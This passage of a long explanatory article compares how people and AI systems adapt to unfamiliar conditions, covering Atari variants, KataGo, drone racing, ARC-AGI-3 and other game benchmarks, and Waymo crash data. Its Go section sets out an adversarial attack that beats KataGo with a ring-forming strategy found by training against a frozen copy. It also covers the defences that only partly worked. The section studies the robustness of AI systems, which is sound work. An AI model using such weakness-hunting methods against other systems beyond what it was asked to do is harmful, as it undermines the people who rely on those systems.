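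SCoBots lost least because they represent the game as objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size. They choose each move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. Object-based programs like these performed almost as well when only colours changed. They did much worse after most changes to how the game worked, since locating the objects doesn't help much if the rule for reacting to them no longer fits.

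IMPALA is a different sort of exception. It lost a great deal, but it had so far to fall that its average on the variants stayed above the expert human level. That level comes from a scale on which random play scores 0 and an expert scores 1:

normalised score = (program's score − random score) / (expert's score − random score)

A program at 4 on this scale can lose half its score and still be at 2, so someone who only wanted points might still choose IMPALA. But the experts played only the original games, not the variants. Most variants are easier, so an expert might have scored higher on them, and IMPALA might not have beaten that score.

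The comparison also somewhat favours people. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variants because most programs had done worse on them and the researchers expected people not to, so the results can't show how often people cope better with a randomly chosen change. The human players all played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes on the original, so some of their improvement may be practice. They could also learn during the 15 minutes, while the programs' policies were frozen. None of this explains the most telling result, that a program with 900 hours of experience can do worse when a game gets easier.

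### What people bring to a new game

Someone who plays Kangaroo for the first time already expects monkeys to be dangerous and ladders to be climbable. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such expectations help by removing them. They built a game in which the player climbs platforms and ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it in several ways, keeping the rules, layout and shortest route the same. They also made a version with an unusual way of climbing ladders. A different group of 120 people played each version. The players knew how to move but not what the goal was.

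| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
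| Objects hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 people did. With all the visual clues gone, people moved around almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Several players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The researchers also made a harder version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, and struggled with it themselves even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

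A learning program played a smaller game of the same kind, because the full game was too hard for it. It learned about as quickly with the objects disguised or hidden as with the original pictures. It took nearly twice as long only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because the design of its network makes it tend to treat similar-looking things the same way.

The program learned each version from scratch, so it had no expectations that the new pictures could upset, and its result doesn't show that it was better at adapting. The Atari programs faced a different test, because they learned one version and then had to play another. People were still far quicker than the program. They needed about 6,500 key presses on a redrawn version of the small game, up from about 3,000 on the original, while the program needed about 4 million for either version.

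Much of what looks like human adaptability is therefore knowledge people bring with them. This supports those who think the gap can close, because machines can acquire knowledge too, but it doesn't show that knowledge explains the whole gap. The program needed about 600 times as many key presses to finish the small game as people playing without the familiar pictures. Those people still knew how gravity and arrow keys work, however, which the program didn't.

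The most basic knowledge helped people most. Hiding where the objects were hurt people's performance more than hiding what they were, and infants have some notion of an object long before they can name a key or a ladder. A machine that has learned only facts about keys and doors may therefore lack the knowledge that helps most.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues drew a robot and a princess and hid rewards elsewhere on the screen. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

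### Superhuman Go programs and unusual opponents

The variants in these experiments were ones that researchers happened to think of, but an opponent can search for the situations in which a program plays worst. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human.

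Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although its training used less than 14% as much computing as KataGo's and amateurs could beat it. Roughly, it led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

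Giving KataGo more time to look ahead helped, but it still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

People could learn the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the game records and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the same idea against several more leading programs.

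KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08%, from ring positions. This stopped the original attack, but after further training the attacking program won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

| Defence | Result against newly trained attackers |
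|---|---|
| More practice from ring positions | A version from May 2024 lost 56% of games, even with a lot of search |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then training KataGo against it | Lost 81% of games with moderate search, but only 4% with eight times as much |
| A different kind of neural network | Lost 78% of games |

The defences usually beat the attacks that the programs had trained against, and they made new attacks harder to find. But what the programs learned about one kind of ring didn't carry over to other kinds. To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to deal with, and Tseng and colleagues say that anyone who understands the attack can easily teach a novice to defend against it. Since changing the network didn't help, they suspect that the cause is self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions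 that a very different player would create.

Human players may have similar weak spots, but nobody can look for them by freezing a Go champion and playing millions of games against the copy. Tseng and colleagues also count a program as robust if it avoids blunders that a human would not make, which leaves out the blunders that only humans make. The experiments do show that once someone has found a weakness, a person can correct it after a short explanation, while these programs needed retraining and even then corrected it only partly.

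### Racing drones

Drone racing adds physical problems such as blurred images, vibration and air resistance. Human pilots steer the drone remotely through a series of gates, wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. Speeds can reach 100 km/h or more.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that learned to race in a simulator. The researchers made the simulator more realistic with recordings from the real track. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who each had a week to practise on that track. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

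Each side had some advantages in equipment. Swift could use motion sensors, while the pilots could not feel the drone accelerate. Swift also reacted in 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, but the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe several conditions that human pilots handled better. People can crash at full speed and fly on if the drone still works, but Swift had never trained to do this. They also cope with changes in lighting, while Swift could fail if the track looked different from what it had seen in training. A pilot who is well ahead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift had no information about its opponent, so it flew just as fast whether it was winning or losing. The races weren't designed to measure these differences, but collisions caused eight of Swift's ten losses.

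Later engineers reduced some of these weaknesses. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating three human world champions in knockout races. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, contrasts this with Swift's win in a controlled laboratory. In Abu Dhabi, the organisers built the drones, chose the track and banned outside systems for tracking the drones' positions.

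The Delft drone's fastest run took 16.56 seconds, while the fastest human time in the knockout races was 19.14 seconds. The official results list no finishing time for any of the three champions in the races they lost to the drone, so the champions evidently didn't always recover from trouble either. The drone also has no listed time for the final, which it presumably won by getting further.

Bahnam and colleagues had trained the drone's controllers in a simulator that randomly varied the physics. For most controllers, it varied most quantities by 40% or more. The drone stayed stable during the fastest lap, even though the real forces on it sometimes differed by more than 30% from the values its designers had assumed. It also completed the course when a faulty cable corrupted half of its camera images. When the cable corrupted 75% of them, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable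 image, got through one gate and crashed into the next.

The drone's developers did some of the adapting. In sharp turns, the forces sometimes went beyond what its motion sensor could measure, and the drone crashed. The team changed the software to use predicted values whenever this happened. One controller completed two of four flights before the change and all three afterwards. The drone could not have made this correction by itself, although a team maintaining a drone can reasonably count its own repairs as part of the system.

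The Delft drone still couldn't detect other drones, and in a four-drone race it flew into another and finished third. It also relied on the gates being rectangular. Bahnam and colleagues say people can easily adapt to gates of other shapes without training, but they didn't test this.

Human pilots have won races since. *On Your Own* (2025), a paper from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, covers racing without equipment on the track to help the drone. It reports a best lap of 5.04 seconds for the human pilot and 5.60 for the autonomous drone, and the human also won head to head. In January 2026, the world champion Minchan Kim beat a drone from the same institute five races to four. DroneDJ (2026) and Bernama report that the drone hit a gate in the deciding race and failed to recover, the weakness that Kaufmann and colleagues had described in Swift.

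A single crash after eight evenly split races is weak evidence for DroneDJ's view that human instinct still matters when things go wrong. Kim was also flying a course that he "knew by heart" (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*), so the race is better evidence about recovering from a mistake than about coping with an unfamiliar track.

### From specialist systems to general-purpose models

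As Chollet argued, a specialist system's high score is poor evidence that it can adapt. KataGo played far better than human champions on ordinary boards but lost to a strategy that amateurs can beat. How to make such systems more adaptable is less clear. Blüml and colleagues would build in human assumptions, such as a world made of objects, and SCoBots provide some evidence for this approach. The Delft drone better supports Madan's view that varied training matters most, although in Go even nine rounds of new opponents didn't provide enough variety.

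All the programs in these experiments learned a single game or a single kind of race, and nearly all had stopped learning before conditions changed. None was a general-purpose model. Such a model has been trained on text about keys, doors and monkeys, so it starts an unfamiliar game with some of the knowledge that Dubey and colleagues kept their players from using. With a suitable harness, it can also detect that a plan has failed and try another without retraining. It might cope with stopped cars or a motionless Pong opponent where a specialist system fails.

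Broad training doesn't guarantee this, because a model can learn shortcuts from varied data too. Tseng and colleagues note that language models also fail badly when people deliberately look for their weaknesses. Testing a current model on these same games wouldn't settle much, because descriptions of Atari games and of the ring attack in Go have been public for years. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses games created for the test.

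## New games with unstated rules: people and general-purpose models

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how quickly a person or a model can work out an unknown system by acting on it. Its developers made 135 games and tried to keep each one unlike existing video games and the rest of the set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes one check, in which two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

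### What players see and what they have to find out

The player sees a grid of coloured squares and, depending on the game, can use up to five keys, an undo key and clicks on squares. The player isn't told what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. The instructions for models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise cover only how to submit a move. Human testers got the same instructions, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. But they saw the grid as a picture, while models get it as text.

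The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects, and the colours have no conventional meaning, so players can't use much of what helped people in Dubey and colleagues' experiment, such as knowing that keys open doors. People can still use the basic knowledge of objects and goals that Lake and colleagues describe in infants, and models may have learned it in training.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has already learned. Guessing doesn't get a player far, because the developers tested each game with a program that made a million random moves and rejected the game if the program completed any level after the first.

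Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private. It made them harder than the public games and deliberately different, so that training a model on the public ones would help less. It tests companies' models on 55 of the private games and uses the other 55 for a prize competition.

### The human players

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Each person played about nine games in a 90-minute session, with one attempt of up to roughly 20 minutes at each. About ten people tried each game.

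The foundation kept a game if at least two testers completed every level, so its statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that most people can. People completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Every player finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

### How the score compares action counts

For each level, ARC Prize takes the people who completed it and finds the median number of actions they used. This is the human baseline, h. If a model completes the level in a actions, then

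level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. One that takes 8 would score 156%, but scores are capped at 115%. (This cap comes from the paper's text. Its equation applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%.) In practice, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline, here 50 actions, and an unfinished level scores zero. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

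Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, where S₁ is the score on the first level, S₂ on the second and so on,

game score = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + 3·S₃ + 4·S₄ + 5·S₅) / 15

A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Another rule prevents it from raising that score by completing those levels faster. If it gets stuck after the first level, it scores at most 6.7%.

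The baseline was originally the second-best player's result on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median in spring 2026 because one exceptional, sometimes lucky, run could set the standard. In at least one level, an uninformed choice at the start could put the lowest action count out of reach. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that someone who beat the baseline on almost every level could make up for one poor result. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores. They matter more now that models score near the top of the scale, because a score of 100% no longer requires matching the second-best of ten people.

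The median is still a demanding standard, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. In the game that only 2 of 14 people finished, the baseline for the last level comes from those two. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. So "human parity" on this test means matching the people who succeeded rather than the average tester.

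### From under 1% to human parity

At the launch in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It would have scored far higher by matching people on just the first level of every game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and that both stayed below 1% that spring.

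Scores then rose quickly. The table shows scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. The standard harness lets a model carry notes forward, and the provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next.

| Release | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
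| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 30.2% comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which also reports that Opus 5 solved five games no model had solved before. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on results that the foundation published on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the higher scores without naming the harness, but they match the adapter scores that Faisal gives for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

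Many recent models still do badly. On the same list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. Inkling 2 Small had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles that involve no interaction. Evidently, a model can be good at finding the rule in a fixed puzzle and still be unable to explore a game.

The action counts are better evidence of human parity than the overall score because they measure how much experience a model needed. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that models might one day finish the games but would need to explore much more than people do. Instead, models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people once they understand it.

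GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest that it reached its result by building a model of each game. It invented a shorthand for recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

It is unclear how new the games were to the model. ARC Prize believes that companies' models had been trained on a lot of material like its earlier puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites a Gemini model that named the right colour for each number in a puzzle, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. Between March and September, a company could likewise have generated thousands of games resembling the 25 public ones and trained its model on them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the private games differ enough that such practice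 would have helped less than usual. But the rise in scores from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months could reflect some practice at this kind of game as well as a better general ability to learn.

### The dispute over what a model may remember

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. After looking at its play, they attributed the low score to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see only its past moves and the short notes it had attached to them, so it had to work the game out again each turn.

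The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 squares, so the record could hold about 40 screens at most. On a long level, the model could no longer access what it had tried at the beginning.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. These changes raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither score is comparable with the 7.8%, which comes from the harder private games.

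ARC Prize had already explained in the spring why it prefers a bare harness. It wants to measure what a model can do by itself, and a clever enough harness can contain much of the solution. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. Its example doesn't clearly support that conclusion, because the Duke researchers hadn't worked with either game and their harness still helped enormously on one of them.

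This objection applies to software designed for these games, but OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products. Neither setting includes advice about how to explore a grid or infer a goal.

ARC Prize responded in September by publishing both scores. It still defends the standard harness, arguing that a model gets all the information it needs to solve each game and only has to decide what to write down, which it believes a truly general system should be able to do. A common interface also makes it easier to compare models from different companies. With the provider adapter, some of what the model retains is visible only to the provider, so ARC Prize cannot check it.

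The provider adapter is the closer match for comparing models with people. Human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered their reasoning from one key press to the next. The standard harness is more like a control room where a new operator takes over after every action, with only a log of recent events and the last operator's notes. A model that does well under the standard harness has shown that it writes good notes, a useful skill that the human players weren't asked to use.

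The gap between the two harnesses also suggests that GPT-6 Astra's main difficulty was retaining what it had learned. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% whether ARC Prize set it to reason a great deal or not at all. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Its best score with the standard harness is still above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester on easier games, so GPT-6 Astra probably beat the average tester with either harness.

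Matching adapters doesn't account for every kind of help a model may receive. In another setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no similar tools.

### What a game costs

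People were much cheaper. ARC Prize paid each tester $115 per session, or $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, which is 27 times the basic fee for a person's attempt. Its best run with the standard harness cost about $475 per game.

The cost gap narrows when measured per completed game, because people often failed. At the 42% completion rate for the public games, each game a person completed cost about $35, including the bonus. Private games are harder, so the cost per completed game would be higher for them. GPT-6 Astra still cost perhaps ten times as much.

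ARC Prize also calculates that if a brain ran on mains power, its electricity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. This figure is of little use to a buyer, because hiring a person costs more than the energy their brain uses, and the price of using a model covers computers and staff as well as power.

Cheaper systems are already doing well. In July, a harness called Tycho reached 100% on the public games for $2,986, or about $120 per game, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Its designers could study those games in advance, so the price is more informative than the score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an openly available model compressed to run on a single graphics processor without internet access. It tests its guesses about a game with short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected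 ideas and reusable programs. In nine hours, it scored 75.56% on the prize competition's public leaderboard. It did not train on the test games, so it kept anything it learned about them in its notes and files.

### Games adapted from app stores

A test from early 2026 had a very different result. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) took 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam, and used a language model to write simplified versions that all run in the same way. They recruited 106 people online, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven models played every game three times.

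The models were too slow to play in real time, so the researchers paused the game after every second. During each pause, the model received recent screenshots and its own notes, and chose its key presses for the next second. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people did.

The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. If a model scored 25% of the human median on two-thirds of the games and 1% on the rest, its geometric mean would be about 8.5%, although its ordinary average would be 17%. In the actual results, the models made almost no progress on roughly 30 to 40% of the games, reached roughly 10 to 30% of the human level on most of the others, and beat the median person on a few easy ones.

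Slow reactions don't explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, which need little speed or coordination. They had most trouble in games that required them to remember earlier events, plan ahead or work out how something behaved.

These results are consistent with the later ones on ARC-AGI-3, because the models tested were older and included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The slightly newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also failed on ARC-AGI-3 in March. Ying and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do on the same games. The games also tested something slightly different from learning an unknown system, because models got a description of each game and the human players had probably played similar ones on their phones.

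### Text games with counterintuitive rules

In a more recent test, current models did almost as well as the best human players and far better than the average one. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. Players know the goal and see a list of possible actions, but have to find out which ones work. They play the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each, and can use what they learned in earlier rounds.

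Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The researchers scaled the scores so that 100 was the best possible result, or an estimate of it. They compared players by both their highest score and their average over all rounds.

| Player | Peak score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, with the Claude Code harness | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the OpenCode harness | 80.1 | 61.0 |
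| Best three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with the OpenCode harness | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| All eligible participants | 43.6 | 31.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that top human players still reach higher peaks than the models. Their figures show this, but the human score of 84.3 combines the highest peak in each game, drawn from up to 20 people, while each model's score is the average of three attempts. If a model's three attempts peaked at 40, 60 and 80, it would score 60, whereas three people with those peaks would produce a top human score of 80. Choosing the best of more than 20 people gives an even larger advantage.

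A typical participant did much worse than the leading models. Only one combination of model and method that the researchers tested, GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode, peaked below the human average of 43.6. But the models had an advantage because OpenCode and Claude Code let them write and run programs, which the students could not do. In a game about predicting a machine's outputs, Opus 5 used programs to search for the hidden formula and then to check that no other formula fitted.

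The best human players did better in games that reward finding a new strategy, and the models did better in games that depend on calculation or a long series of steps. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Opus 5 wrote itself the rule "never combine tier-3 gems" after one failed attempt, then kept repeating a plan that worked moderately well. Thalmann and Schulz describe the same kind of mistake in people who settle on a rule that is too simple.

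Li and colleagues suggest that people recover better from setbacks because they try more varied strategies. After a drop in score, the top three people reached a new personal best in the next round 13 times out of 39 (33%), compared with 52 out of 238 (22%) for Opus 5 using six methods. That difference could easily be chance. The researchers had also chosen those people for their high peak scores, which makes new personal bests more likely, and the comparison left out the best-performing harnesses.

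The students sometimes gave up on testing. In the game about predicting a machine, the two with the highest peaks made 57 tests between them in the first round, but only one in the last two rounds combined. They may have been tired, bored or sure that they knew the answer. A model will keep testing for as long as somebody pays to run it, which is an advantage in a long investigation.

In half the games, the characters or objects change from round to round while the rules stay the same, much as Blüml and colleagues changed Atari games without making them harder. Opus 5 learned only slightly more slowly with these changes, but the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 improved at less than half its usual rate. Some models remembered the position of a menu item that had worked and chose that position again, although the dishes had changed. Specialist systems learn similar shortcuts in training, but these models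 picked this one up within a few rounds. The researchers didn't measure how much the changes slowed people down.

Together with the results on ARC-AGI-3, this makes it hard to argue that only people can learn an unknown system from a few interactions. With the right harness, the best models now need fewer actions than most people who succeed at the same games. Lake and colleagues' Frostbite comparison was accurate for the programs of its time.

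### Time, noise and costly mistakes

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a car or a chemical plant. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The games also don't advance until the player moves, so a model can take as long as it needs. Ying and colleagues tested people in real time, but had to pause the games for the models. A model that needs 12 seconds to deal with each second of events can't control a skidding car, even if it would eventually choose the right action.

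In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so pressing a key once can be enough to learn what it does. An operator in a real plant has to allow for faulty gauges, delayed effects and chance variation, and may need to see an effect several times before trusting it. The model that stopped trying a whole class of gems after one failure was already overgeneralizing from a single result, and would probably do so more often where results varied by chance.

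Mistakes in these games also have minor consequences. Players learn by trying things, and can restart a level if they get into trouble. In many of the ARC-AGI-3 games, they can also undo a move. A disastrous move lowers the score more than a harmless one only if it takes more moves to recover from. GPT-6 Astra failed to beat the median person's action count on about 4% of levels, which barely lowered its score. In an aircraft, what happened in those cases would matter a great deal, and a plant operator cannot open a valve just to see what it does.

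Finally, everyone who plays one of these games knows from the start that it is unfamiliar and expects to explore. A driver or pilot usually has to notice first that the familiar rules have stopped working, while still doing a task that had seemed routine.

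## Driving: crash rates and unusual road situations

Driving offers the largest real-world comparison of people and machines at a control task. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a taxi service in 15 US metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars share the streets with human drivers, cannot stop the traffic to think, and cannot restart after a mistake. They injure people far less often than human drivers do. But Waymo has also had to recall them repeatedly for mishandling school buses, flooded roads, closed lanes and police officers directing traffic. (Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where they may drive.)

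### The average record

By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark, counting every crash regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
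| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The 95% figure comes from about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. That difference is much too large to be due to chance. Deaths are harder to judge because they are rare. Americans have recently had a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over this distance. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, has long warned against drawing conclusions about deaths from so few miles.

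To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash reports and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the service uses, and leave out freeways. Then they adjust for location, because crashes are more common in dense districts. If the cars do most of their driving downtown, the human crash rate for downtown gets most of the weight in the benchmark.

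The researchers also adjust the human rate for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers divide the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. They don't correct the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. If some of those crashes also go unreported, the benchmark makes people look slightly safer than they are.

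The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, so that it can be compared with a robotaxi's record. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles, the same as a robotaxi that hits somebody after 100 miles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting vehicles nearly doubles the benchmark rate.

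The self-driving cars had 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Most of the difference between the cities comes from the human rates, which were 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The cars' own rates were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86.

A peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which the cars did significantly worse than people. The largest improvement was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes (margin of error 87% to 99%). In the newer data, the cars still have 96% fewer of these, but only 48% fewer injury crashes in which one vehicle runs into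 the back of another. These include crashes in which someone hits the Waymo car from behind, which its software can do less to prevent.

These types describe how vehicles collided, and none singles out crashes in unfamiliar conditions. A car that crashed in floodwater might be counted with cars that hit a lamp post on a clear day. The table would also leave out a car that drove into floodwater without injuring anyone or setting off an airbag.

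The benchmark also includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring how its service affects road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive in each city. The comparison is useful to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but less useful for judging whether an alert person would cope better than the car with an unusual situation, because most of the cars' advantage could come from never being drunk or distracted.

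Weather may also bias the comparison, because Waymo can suspend its service when a storm is likely to flood the roads, while the human crash record includes trips people made in such weather. The location adjustment cannot correct for this because it uses annual averages of how much people drive in each area. Waymo publishes its crash list and its mileage by area, so outsiders can check the calculation or try another benchmark.

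### Similar crashes and attentive drivers

In a 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver-assistance systems to about 35,000 crashes of ordinary vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. The vehicles with automated driving did better in most circumstances but worse in two. By the study's measure, they were 5.25 times as likely as ordinary vehicles to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely to crash in turns.

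The study compares crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven, so these figures do not show that an automated vehicle is five times as likely as a person to crash at dusk. Suppose that over the same distance people have 500 crashes, 2% of them at dusk, and automated vehicles have 100, 10% of them at dusk. Each group has had 10 crashes at dusk, even though dusk accounts for five times as large a share of the automated vehicles' crashes. A fleet that did more of its driving at dusk would also have a higher share of its crashes then.

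The data are also old, ending in 2022, and they combine several companies' systems, many of them test vehicles with a person on board to take over. Waymo's recent record at intersections, where most turns happen, looks much better. Dusk is also a familiar condition. If the result is right, it probably reflects difficulty with low sun and shadows, which sensors can have even after recording many evenings.

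In 2022, Waymo tried to separate attention from skill by comparing its software with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", meaning sober and already looking at the danger. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers, first with the model and then with the software. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software 75%. Including crashes that became less severe, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software by 93%. Constant attention would therefore have prevented most of the harm, and the software added a smaller improvement.

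The company designed both the model and the test, and has replaced the software many times since. The simulations also began when another road user was already creating the danger. They tested how quickly and well a driver reacted, but not whether the driver could work out what a row of cones meant.

Waymo used the model again after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The company said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that the model driver would still have been going about 14 mph. That is a real advantage in reaction, but the comparison starts from the car's own speed, and a careful person might already have been driving more slowly outside a school. Two federal agencies opened investigations, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Reuters, in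 Claims Journal, 2026).

### Dark signals, floods and closed lanes

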